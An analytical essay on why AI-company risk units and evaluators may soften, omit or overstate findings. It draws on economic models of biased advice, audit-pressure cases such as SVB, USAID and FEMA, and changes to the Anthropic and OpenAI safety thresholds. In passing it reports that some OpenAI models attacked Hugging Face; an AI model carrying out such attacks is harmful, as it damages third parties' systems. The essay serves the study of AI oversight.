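An adviser may have no preference about the decision and still shade a report, if the person who reads it also judges the adviser's work. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies firms that rely on a supervisor's subjective assessment of staff. The firm wants its staff to investigate thoroughly but can't easily tell whether they have. A supervisor can reward reports that match their own impression, since careful work should usually agree with whatever the supervisor has correctly noticed. Staff then have a reason to guess the supervisor's opinion and shift their reports towards it.

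Suppose the chief executive has used the new model for a week and puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, while an evaluator's tests suggest 40%. If the evaluator's bonus depends on appearing to have good judgment, the evaluator might report 20%. The chief executive then sees an expert roughly confirm their own view and becomes more confident in it for no good reason.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and keep its staff honest, even though they may then work less hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their result shows that the two need not conflict, but not that companies write such contracts.

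The same pressure can affect the remedy a unit proposes as well as its estimate of the danger. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), by Che, Dessein and Kartik, an adviser recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can also reject them all. The adviser tends to recommend projects that look good to the decision-maker, even when another would be better for both. In the launch example, rejecting everything means launching on Thursday as planned. A unit that believes the two-week trial is best might recommend limiting who can use the model, because the chief executive is more likely to accept that than a delay. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group a similar incentive by instructing it to keep its recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive".

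### Honest advisers who don't want to look like alarmists

Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that an adviser may withhold a warning even when it wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. The decision-maker can't tell whether the adviser is impartial or favours one decision whatever the evidence. For a risk unit, the equivalent is a chief executive who suspects that some safety staff would object to any launch.

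Suppose the chief executive thinks the unit is equally likely to be impartial or alarmist, and that an alarmist unit always warns. The chance of real danger is 50%, and the unit's private reading of the evidence is right 75% of the time. If the chief executive fully trusted the unit, a warning would raise the estimated chance of danger from 50% to 75%. Because the chief executive suspects the unit may be alarmist, a warning raises it only to 58%.

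Once the truth comes out, the chief executive also updates their opinion of the unit. Morris's formulas give these figures for the chance that the unit is impartial, starting from 50%:

| The unit's report | Danger proves real | Danger proves unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 43% | 20% |
| Reassurance | 100% | 100% |

An alarmist would also have issued the warning, so a warning lowers the unit's standing even when it proves right. Reassurance clears the unit of suspicion, even if it proves wrong, because an alarmist would never have given it. The model is a plausible description of how people judge motives, but it leaves out competence, and a real chief executive would hardly admire a unit that had missed a disaster.

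Whether the unit gives way depends on how much it has at stake in later decisions. If it cares only about Thursday's launch, it warns. But it may also want to be heard on next year's models, and a reputation for alarmism would make its later advice less useful. With the numbers above, the unit no longer always reports honestly once later decisions matter to it about twelve times as much as the present one. That is unlikely when the present decision could lead to catastrophe, but plausible when it involves a minor concern about a routine update. If later decisions matter enough, even an impartial unit would give reassurance whatever it had seen. The chief executive knows this, and so learns nothing from the unit's reports.

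The decision-maker's suspicion also has benefits. A biased adviser may moderate its advice to protect its reputation, and the decision-maker gradually learns whom to trust. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the losses. If the chief executive suspects that the unit might be either alarmist or too close to the product team, neither a warning nor a reassurance clearly protects the unit's reputation. When the unit can give more than two answers, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle, so a launch file might list "moderate concern" about nearly everything.

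### Silence as evidence

Morris's result applies only to expert judgements that the adviser can't prove. If the adviser could later show what it had seen, concern for its reputation would encourage it to tell the truth. Much of a risk unit's material, such as test scores, is easier to prove than an analyst's estimate of 40%, because it is recorded in files that others can open.

Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, considered advisers who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. An experiment by Frechette (2017) shows how this differs from cheap talk. An urn holds two blue balls and one red one. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the colour of a drawn ball, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. A sender who may claim anything will always claim red, so in theory the receiver ignores the claim and guesses blue. If the sender may only tell the truth or stay silent,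 a sender with a red ball will reveal it. The receiver can then infer from silence that the ball is blue, and is always right.

The same reasoning applies when danger varies by degree. Suppose a unit wants the model to look safe, perhaps because its head's bonus depends on launches. If the chief executive took silence to mean an average level of danger, a unit with a better-than-average result would reveal it. The chief executive would then take silence to mean a worse-than-average result, so the better half of the remaining units would speak up too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a unit with the worst possible result had nothing to gain by speaking.

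Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the decision-maker knows whether the adviser has any evidence, and this change alone makes hiding possible. Suppose again that every level of danger from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that the chief executive thinks there is a 90% chance that the unit has a result. The unit can then hide any result above about 0.76, which is roughly the worst quarter of possible results. If the unit stays silent, the chief executive assumes a danger of about 0.76, which is bad for the unit but better than revealing the truth. If the chance that a result exists is only 50%, the unit can hide everything above about 0.59, and its silence raises the chief executive's estimate only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.59.

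Leaders can spot missing results more easily when they know which tests to expect. A reader who knows which automated tests go into OpenAI's Capabilities Report can notice if one is missing, but won't notice if an evaluator leaves out an unplanned experiment done in spare time. A company can make omissions easier to notice, without giving the unit any new power, by publishing the list of planned tests internally before anyone runs them.

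### Influence without the right to decide

The adviser's weakness described so far comes from the chief executive's right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argued that this right often gives its holder less control than it seems to. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens.

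In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn about possible projects. If the boss learns enough, the boss chooses the project. Otherwise, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because a project chosen without information could be much worse and their interests partly overlap. If the boss learns the facts only one time in five, a well-informed subordinate gets their way the other four times, despite having no formal power. Bosses with too many subordinates or too little time give up more control.

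This is encouraging for a risk unit, since few chief executives can judge a virology experiment. It is less encouraging if the chief executive hears proposals from two sides. The launch team also has expertise, and on Monday night its proposal is already the plan. Aghion and Tirole's finding that urgent decisions get a more cursory review could then favour the launch team over the unit. They also suggest that a subordinate might hold back a proposal the boss wouldn't like until there is little time to examine it, so a late proposal could arouse suspicion. That suspicion might hurt a unit that got its results on Monday through no fault of its own.

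Formal authority still matters in their model because it affects effort. When the boss steps in more often, the subordinate gains less from investigating and so investigates less. A boss can counter this by building a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. That would help a risk unit with routine launches, but companies created such units for the important launches, where the boss could still overrule them.

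### When leaders might do better to give the decision away

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker who gets vague, slanted advice should usually let the adviser decide, unless the conflict between them is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example with a bias of 0.1, a chief executive who keeps the decision and hears only "low" or "high" has an average squared error of about 0.031. If the unit decides, precaution is always 0.1 too high, so the squared error is 0.01. Handing over the decision remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29.

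That comparison judges outcomes by the chief executive's goals. If the public also wants 0.1 more precaution than the chief executive does, it gets exactly what it wants when the unit decides. Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves a decision-maker who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

The case for delegation is weaker when the only choice is whether to launch. Sørensen, in *Accept or Reject*, found that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the decision is yes or no and the decision-maker has no information of their own. If the chief executive follows the unit's recommendation, the unit has in effect decided. But most launch decisions offer more choices, such as stronger filters, a smaller group of users or a delay of any length, and Dessein's argument for delegation then applies again.

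Liang modelled a junior official who can reach a minister only through a senior official, and found that the senior official's filtering can overturn the case for delegation. Evaluators at OpenAI have a similar problem, because their reports pass through the Safety Advisory Group before reaching the chief executive.

A leader can keep the decision and still get better advice by ruling out some options in advance, a case Li (2013) considered. In the example, the chief executive could promise to choose only 0.26 or 0.74. The unit's split then moves from 0.3 to 0.4, because at 0.4 the unit wants 0.5, which is equally far from both options. The average squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.026, but the chief executive must accept slightly more precaution than they would otherwise choose after each report. A safety policy that fixes the response to a crossed threshold works much the same way,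 as long as leaders can't abandon it when a launch is at stake. Anthropic gave up some of that commitment when it dropped its fixed standards in February 2026.

Another possibility is to give the adviser partial control. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) showed that an adviser gives more informative advice about one activity if it controls a second activity that makes the first more valuable. A risk unit that ran the monitoring of released models might therefore be franker about whether to release them. If the two activities are substitutes, shared control makes the advice less informative.

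In the experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, managers often kept the decision. They were not clearly more willing to delegate when their interests matched the workers', though those who did delegate allowed workers fewer options when interests diverged. Because workers were relatively honest, keeping the decision did less harm than Dessein's theory implies.

### Why engineers may talk to a unit that can't stop them

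A risk unit also depends on what other people tell it, and they may tell it more if it lacks power. Aghion and Tirole also used their model to ask when a subordinate will share what they know with a boss who can overrule them. Better information helps the boss make a good choice but also makes the boss less dependent on the subordinate.

Suppose that when the boss chooses alone, the subordinate gets, on average, half of the maximum benefit they could receive. If the boss stays ignorant, a subordinate with a 70% chance of finding their own favourite project expects 70% of that maximum. They would lose by informing the boss, so they keep quiet. A subordinate with only a 30% chance would gain by talking. In this model, a subordinate whom the boss can't overrule always gains by sharing information, because a better-informed boss can offer useful suggestions but can't take the decision away.

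The engineer can also be seen as the subordinate, with the risk unit as the boss. If the unit has the power to hold launches, an engineer who mentions an odd result may lose a launch they have worked on for months. A unit that only advises can help the engineer fix the problem while leaving the engineer in control. It might then hear about more problems, earlier, and from people who would have avoided a unit with hold power.

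This argument has two difficulties. Engineers who share the unit's goals have less reason to hide things from it, and Aghion and Tirole found that the boss's authority can even encourage communication when interests are close enough. More seriously, if the chief executive acts on most of the unit's warnings, telling the unit is nearly as risky for an engineer as telling someone who can impose a hold. The advantage of having no veto is therefore greatest for a unit whose warnings leaders usually ignore, which is also the unit least able to do anything with what it hears. If rules required engineers to hand over logs and results, the unit would lose less information by being given power, though such rules wouldn't cover worries that nobody has written down.

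### What evidence could tell these explanations apart

The models lead to different expectations about what will change a unit's reports.

| If this changes | Reports should change in this way |
|---|---|
| Leaders act on fewer warnings | The unit stops flagging weaker evidence first |
| Penalties for missed dangers rise | Flags become more numerous, and a smaller share prove right |
| The unit and its leaders drift apart in what they want | Reports use fewer distinct grades of danger, and testing becomes less detailed |
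| Evaluators learn the chief executive's opinion | Their estimates move towards it |
| Leaders begin to suspect the unit of alarmism | Warnings on minor matters soften before warnings on major ones |
| Leaders know in advance which tests the unit will run | Fewer bad results go missing |
| The unit gains hold power | Engineers who fear a delay volunteer less |

Some of these predictions overlap, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they conflict. If the chief executive is eager to launch, Prendergast's and Morris's models both predict softer reports. If the chief executive is privately worried about an AI system, Prendergast's model predicts that evaluators will exaggerate the danger to match that worry. Morris's model predicts that they will still hold back, as long as they think the chief executive suspects them of alarmism.

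When a risk unit gains power, changes in the number of warnings it issues are harder to interpret. A rise could mean that the unit now expects leaders to act, and a fall could mean that engineers have stopped talking to it. Studies of stronger risk functions would need to measure the information the unit receives as well as the warnings it issues. Aghion and Tirole point out that counts of overrides need a similar correction for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected to be overruled.

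## What gets tested and what gets flagged

Long before it writes a report, a risk unit shapes what leaders will hear. It decides which dangers to study, how thoroughly to test for them and when to stop, and it often sets the threshold above which a result counts as a concern.

In the example of the Thursday launch, the unit compared 20 volunteers who used the model with 20 who used a search engine. Suppose it flags a gap between the groups only if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty, a common standard in science. If the model really gives moderate help (half a standard deviation), the trial will miss it about two times in three. With 80 volunteers in each group, the trial would miss it about one time in eight.

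A gap as large as the one the unit found would occur by chance about one time in six. That doesn't meet the one-in-twenty threshold, but it would have counted as a concern if the unit had set the threshold at one in five and accepted more false alarms. Each of these choices has an innocent justification, such as the cost of recruiting volunteers, but someone who would rather not find a problem could make the same choices and give the same reasons.

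### Orders to leave an area alone

Sometimes a superior openly decides what gets audited. Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America about political pressure. *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) reported that 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and 32% had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else. Orders about where to look were almost as common as orders to drop or change an important finding, which 55% had received.

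Miller describes the survey as a "flash survey", but the researchers also ran a focus group and 23 interviews. The survey's percentages count people who had ever received such an order, so they don't show how often it happens or how many auditors obeyed. Auditors who had faced this pressure may also have been more likely to respond. Richard Chambers, who then led the IIA, wouldn't call the pressure commonplace, but thought it "not that uncommon, either".

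Even with those reservations, the figures are worrying for AI companies. Internal auditors usually have the board's support, yet about half of these auditors had been ordered to stay away from something risky. A risk unit that reports only to managers has less support if it wants to refuse such an order. Managers can also narrow its work without giving an order. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) lists cuts to audit staff and budgets among the subtler forms of pressure, and a unit with fewer testers has to leave some things untested.

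Audit plans can miss important risks even when nobody interferes. The IIA (2020) surveyed more than 600 audit executives, and 77% rated cybersecurity a high or very high risk to their organisation. Yet almost a third of audit plans gave no resources to cybersecurity and information technology, and more than half gave none to governance and culture. Some departments may have lacked the skills or relied on specialists elsewhere in the company. But a board that read only the audit reports would have learned little about risks its own auditors considered serious.

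### Findings that are easy to count

Inspectors general (IGs) have more freedom than most auditors to choose their subjects, and their choices show what people without the power to decide tend to look for. Light's *Monitoring Government* draws on detailed interviews with past IGs and examines the political incentives around their findings and the dominance of compliance monitoring (checking whether people followed the rules).

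Looking for broken rules appeals to inspectors general because a violation is hard to dispute and the remedy is usually cheap enough for the agency to accept. The IG can then count the accepted recommendations as achievements. A finding that a whole programme doesn't work takes longer to establish, and the agency's leaders have strong reasons to contest it. An AI risk unit faces a similar choice. It can flag a safety filter that failed a test, which engineers can fix within days, or it can argue that the company's tests can't detect the danger they are meant to detect.

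Examiners can issue many findings and still neglect a danger. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk. They first raised these as written advisories or spoken observations, which carry less weight than formal findings. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

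The examiners had powers that AI risk units lack, but they also depended on approval from above. In interviews for the review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and how others behaved, and they began to collect more evidence before raising a problem. In 2021 the examiners told SVB to expect an enforcement action over its information technology. The Federal Reserve found that they then dropped the matter because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

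This matches the simple model of flagging, which predicts that people who expect leaders not to act will stop raising the weaker cases. But the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct, and it acknowledged that it could not easily judge how much the change in culture had affected its oversight of SVB.

### Changing the model after a breach

SVB's managers responded to a warning by changing the calculation that produced it. The bank held long-term bonds funded by deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. It measured this risk by its economic value of equity, the present value of everything it owned minus that of everything it owed. SVB set internal limits on how far this figure could fall if interest rates changed, and had breached them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank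 did so "to address the limit breach rather than managing the actual risk".

Changing an assumption about deposits can remove a breach, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank has bonds worth 100 and deposits worth 90, and its limit allows a loss of 5 if interest rates rise by two percentage points. Such a rise reduces the value of the bonds by 12. It also makes cheap deposits more valuable to the bank, because borrowing elsewhere would cost more. If the model assumes that deposits stay for two years, this benefit is worth 3.6, so the net loss is 8.4 and the bank is over its limit. If the model assumes that the same deposits stay for four years, the benefit doubles to 7.2 and the net loss falls to 4.8, which is within the limit even though the bank's bonds and depositors haven't changed.

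The Federal Reserve called SVB's assumptions "counterintuitive". Customers generally have more reason to move their money when rates rise, because they can earn more elsewhere.

SVB also changed assumptions that October in its tests of whether it could meet a wave of withdrawals. At the end of August, it was about $18 billion short in the 30-day test. Management revised its methods for two items, which cut the amount the bank needed by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Investigators could not establish what management had intended, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the review. They noted that the new assumptions were materially less conservative and were introduced while the bank was failing its tests badly. Examiners knew about the changes and planned to assess them the following year.

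Once the figure was back within its limit, SVB had no breach to escalate, so nobody had to override a warning. A strong second line might have challenged the new assumptions, but the Federal Reserve found SVB's inadequate for this. The board's risk committee had heard about the earlier breaches of the interest-rate limits, but the full board may not have, because its statement of acceptable risks left that measure out. Bloomberg Law found that SVB also removed the measure, without explanation, from the annual report it published two weeks before it collapsed.

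An AI company can reduce what gets flagged by dropping a test, changing how it scores answers or raising the score that triggers a flag. Many such changes are improvements, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching it had automatically required stronger safeguards, but after the change it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first set, required the stronger safeguards. That may well be right, but outsiders have little way to tell whether such a change is sound or just convenient. It helps if a company records its reason for a change before seeing the results the change affects.

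### When authorities punish silence

Punishing missed dangers can produce the opposite problem, too many reports. Banks in the United States must report transactions they suspect of being money laundering, and the government can fine them for failing to report a suspicious transaction but not for reporting an innocent one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) used a mathematical model to show how large fines can make the reports useless. The bank in the model can't convey everything it knows in a short report, so the authorities learn only whether it reported a transaction.

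Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering, and the bank's monitoring classifies a transaction correctly 80% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has a 31% chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has a 3% chance. Monitoring costs the bank $20 per transaction and filing a report costs $100. The authorities catch 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

| Fine for missing a case | What the bank does | Share of reports that are laundering |
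|---|---|---|
| Below about $11,500 | Doesn't monitor reliably | Few or no useful reports |
| $11,500 to $74,000 | Reports only what looks suspicious | 31% |
| Above $74,000 | Reports everything | 10% |

These figures apply Takáts's formulas to invented costs. With the highest fines, banks report even transactions that look clean, because leaving them out is too risky. The authorities then learn nothing from a report, because a reported transaction is no more likely to involve laundering than one picked at random.

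Takáts found a similar pattern in American data. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, began to issue its own fines in 2002, and these grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions rose by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

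The national figures can't show that the fines caused all this, because the attacks of September 2001 changed both the law and investigators' priorities. Meinzer (*Know your red flags*, 2025) also linked a sharp rise in filings to record fines. But stricter enforcement doesn't always lower quality. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. Unger and van Waarden (*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, 2009) found that in the Netherlands the number of reports fell while their quality improved, which they attributed to differences in legal institutions and legal culture.

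One difference may be that an inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on the outcome. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. An AI company could get some of the effect of a fee by making its risk unit rank its concerns, since moving one concern up the list would push another down.

### When a finding sets off an automatic response

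Some AI safety policies require the company to add safeguards or stop once a model crosses a capability threshold. This strengthens a unit that can only escalate, because its finding can hold up a launch without anyone having to persuade the chief executive. But it also shifts pressure from the leaders' decision to the unit's finding. A manager who wants to launch can't easily argue for ignoring the policy, so they argue that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

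A binding threshold could therefore make a unit either more or less willing to speak up. In the earlier arithmetic, certainty that leaders would act lowered the line for flagging from 20% to 5%. If colleagues' anger at the delay also multiplied the harm to the unit from flagging by six, the line would rise to 30%.

Companies can offset some of this pressure by choosing who has to prove what. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 14 May 2025 required staff to show that a model was safely below a threshold. They had to make a compelling case that they had considered every serious way of misusing the model, test versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of tests. If they couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company would treat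 the model as having crossed it.

In the same month, Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) as a precaution. It could not rule out that a new model had reached the relevant threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from most thieves. Anthropic expected the security work to need roughly 5–10% of its employees.

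This rule made an evaluator's job easier because the unit only had to report its doubt. In the biology example, neither result proves that the model gives substantial help, but neither rules it out, so the safeguards would apply. The chief executive and the RSO, who had the most reason to worry about a delay, still decided whether the evidence was good enough, and their finding could cause a delay.

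The activation is good evidence that a company can accept a burdensome conclusion from inconclusive tests, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the burden were greater. With ASL-3 safeguards in place, Anthropic could release the model. If it had been unable to rule out the next threshold for weapons, it expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet fully defined. For advanced AI research, the next level would have required security against theft by governments. When a finding requires safeguards that a company can't provide, the company has to pause, and the pressure to avoid that finding would be greatest then.

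Under the policy, Anthropic ran full tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a gain equivalent to at least four times as much computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements from later training and better techniques. The RSO could order full tests in other cases. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough work. The change gives evaluators more time to test thoroughly, but it also allows a model to improve for longer before anyone fully tests it.

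### Why Anthropic gave up binding thresholds

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this system. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that one of the company's reasons was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended the change in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards had taken and argued that the highest level of security against governments isn't currently possible.

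The incentive argument is unusual because Anthropic, the company making it, had the incentive itself. The argument doesn't show that any evaluator there softened a result, and Anthropic also stood to gain from dropping the commitment. But if the people who ran the old system thought it discouraged honest findings, other companies with binding thresholds should probably expect the same effect.

Anthropic gave two further reasons in the policy itself. The world might become less safe if Anthropic paused while less careful competitors continued. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid" and could not specify in advance which tests would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy's standard is instead a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry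 but does not promise to meet it alone.

The company also removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, a model that reached it would have required stronger security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. An evaluator who finds that a model can replace a junior researcher can still report it, but that finding no longer triggers anything by itself.

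Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They worried that it would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have alarmed the public and governments, while a published report that admits high risk and defends the launch anyway won't have the same effect. They also pointed out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

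They were persuaded partly because the old commitment had been weaker than it looked. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't taking equivalent measures. They argued that if the company had kept its promise to pause and relied on that exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The exception would have shifted the pressure to a different finding, about competitors.

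The new policy still leaves some pressure against concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, so conceding that another model has crossed that threshold adds little to its obligations. But if it concludes that a model meets the two-years-in-one threshold for AI research, it must commission an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on that model, and it may have to delay development if it has a clear lead. If incentives matter as much as the company implies, its reports should be franker about biology than about automated research.

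### From "may" to "does" at OpenAI

OpenAI kept a binding threshold and declared that a model had crossed it. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the suspicion from August that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model the company had put at that level.

The additional testing in the intervening weeks shows how much a finding can depend on how thorough the testing is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and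 combined them into complete attacks. If OpenAI had stopped at the first test, it could truthfully have kept describing the danger as possible.

The finding did lead OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But the post that confirmed the Critical rating also announced that OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. By then the rating meant restricted access and a delay of weeks, not a cancelled product. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, which probably made understating the finding riskier than usual.

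OpenAI had also begun to slow its work in August, when it knew only that Astra might have reached the threshold. Leaving the question open would not have prevented that delay, so the company had less reason to avoid the deeper tests. If only a confirmed crossing had slowed the work, the easiest course would have been to stop testing while the result was still uncertain.

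## How findings are worded, edited and recorded

After testing, someone has to put the results into words for the people who will decide. The results of the 40-volunteer trial in the opening example could be described in many ways. The gap between the groups was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average plan made with the model was better than about two thirds of the plans made without it. But with so few volunteers, the 95% margin of error is wide, running from a slight disadvantage for the people who used the model to an advantage that would put their average plan ahead of six in seven of the plans made without it.

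| Wording in the launch file | What it leaves out | Decision it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no statistically significant difference between the two groups." | A trial this small usually misses moderate help | Launch on Thursday |
| "Volunteers with the model drew up better plans, and the model beat our specialists on the written test." | Luck would produce such a gap about one time in six | Treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards before launching |
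| "The trial was too small to tell, and a larger one would take two weeks." | The evidence so far leans towards danger | Wait for the larger trial |

All three statements are true, and a chief executive who read only one of them might think the right decision was obvious. A fuller report would give the size of the gap, the margin of error, the result of the written test and the analyst's estimate of 40%. But a long report needs a summary, and the summary's first line will probably resemble one of the three statements.

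A finding's author might not choose its wording alone. A superior can order a change, or the team whose model is under review can ask for one and negotiate over it. The author may also soften the wording before anyone else reads it.

### Four hundred missing criticisms

Drafts rarely become public. An exception is a set of audit drafts from the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran American foreign aid. The Washington Post's *Whistleblowers say USAID’s IG removed critical details from public reports* (2014) compared draft and final versions of 12 audits from 2011 to 2013. The reporters tracked how auditors described USAID and its offices abroad, and found that more than 400 negative references had disappeared by the final versions. In one audit the number fell from 113 to 61, and in another from 170 to 13.

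Counting negative references can mislead. An auditor who deletes a criticism repeated ten times removes ten negative references but only one finding. Audit drafts are also mostly criticism, so any shortening will remove a lot of it. And leaked drafts are likely to be the ones that changed most. Still, ordinary trimming can hardly explain the loss of 92% of the negative references in a single audit.

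*New Report of IG Concealment*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, described a 2013 letter from Senator Tom Coburn, who had been investigating complaints from USAID's inspector general's office. Whistleblowers alleged that managers there "routinely" pressed auditors to drop findings that made USAID's programmes look bad, and punished those who refused. According to *Critical comments removed from report* (2014), some auditors thought the acting inspector general, Michael Carroll, wanted to avoid controversy while he waited to be confirmed in the permanent job. Carroll withdrew after his nomination had been pending for sixteen months, and declined to discuss why.

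If the auditors were right about the motive, legal independence didn't protect the reports, because the head of the office still wanted something from the people the reports might annoy. The head of an AI risk unit who hopes for promotion is in a similar position, but has no statute guaranteeing independence.

Tyson (2014) reported in *USAID watchdog seeks to restore credibility following misconduct allegations* that the USAID inspector general's office promised to work with "stakeholders" to ensure its credibility. The office didn't concede that it had buried anything. The State Department defended the changes to an audit of USAID's work in Egypt. Its spokeswoman told reporters that the draft had contained inaccuracies, which a meeting with the inspector general's staff had cleared up.

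*USAID Tamped Down Internal Criticism Over Egypt Work*, the Amwal Al Ghad article that carried that reply, also reported that some of the missing findings had gone into confidential "management letters" and financial documents. USAID's managers could therefore have known about a problem and fixed it, while Congress and the public read a report that left the problem out. An AI company could do the same by giving the chief executive a frank memo and the board a mild summary.

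### Edits that make a report better

The State Department's defence may be correct, and it applies to many edits. The people who run a programme often know things its auditors don't, such as why a payment was late. Auditors should correct mistakes even when the correction helps the agency.

Softer wording can also be more accurate. Suppose an evaluator writes that the new model "makes amateurs dangerous", and an editor changes this to "volunteers who used the model drew up somewhat better plans, though chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six". The edited version is much closer to what the unit found. The Post's method would presumably have counted the change as the removal of a negative reference.

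A fair editor would be as strict with reassuring sentences as with alarming ones. If a draft claims that the trial "found no evidence of danger", the editor should add that the trial would miss moderate help two times in three. If the editor qualifies only the alarming sentences, the report can mislead even when each edit is reasonable. So it helps to compare how both kinds of sentence were edited, which a count of negative references doesn't show.

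Managers may also want a report to look worse. Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines When an Audit Leader Changes Your Findings* gives reasons why an audit manager might change a finding or its rating. The manager may fear that a very critical report will attract too much attention, or may want it to attract more. Internal politics and personal relationships with other managers can also influence the decision.

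One way to separate corrections from pressure is to keep the original finding and print the objection beside it. Anthropic does something similar when it sends internal reviewers' comments to its board with the Risk Report. The board can then judge the dispute for itself, but it has more to read.

### Reports with no room for bad news

In 2019 the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdrew 13 reports on the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) first response to various disasters. The reports had concluded that the response was efficient or effective, but the office admitted that they lacked enough evidence for this (DHS OIG, 2019). The problems began before drafting. The office blamed a flawed report model, changes that senior leaders had communicated and managed poorly, and failures in planning, supervision and fact-checking.

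Two senior officials, John Kelly and D. Michael Beard, made the changes in 2011. Government Executive (2019) reported that under the new approach staff came to think of the disaster reviews as "feel good" reports. *FEMA Oversight Agency Whitewashed Disaster Response Audits* (2019), published by the housing charity NLIHC, reports that Kelly told staff to leave systemic problems out of these reviews and put them in separate "spin-off reports".

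Auditors reviewing FEMA's response to the 2016 floods in Louisiana found it dangerously slow, with thousands of people homeless for months, according to The Daily Beast's *Watchdog Praised FEMA Response in Feel Good Reports*. The published report left out these findings and praised the response.

Kelly had become acting IG by the time of the withdrawals and took no part in the review that led to them. He announced his retirement soon afterwards. HSToday's *The DHS IG's Office* describes an interview in which he denied ordering staff to misrepresent FEMA's work. NLIHC's *Head of FEMA Oversight Agency Resigns Over Whitewashed Reports* (2019) noted that the review did not find he had acted for personal gain. Kelly fairly clearly pressed for the new format, but it is much less clear that he meant it to deceive anyone.

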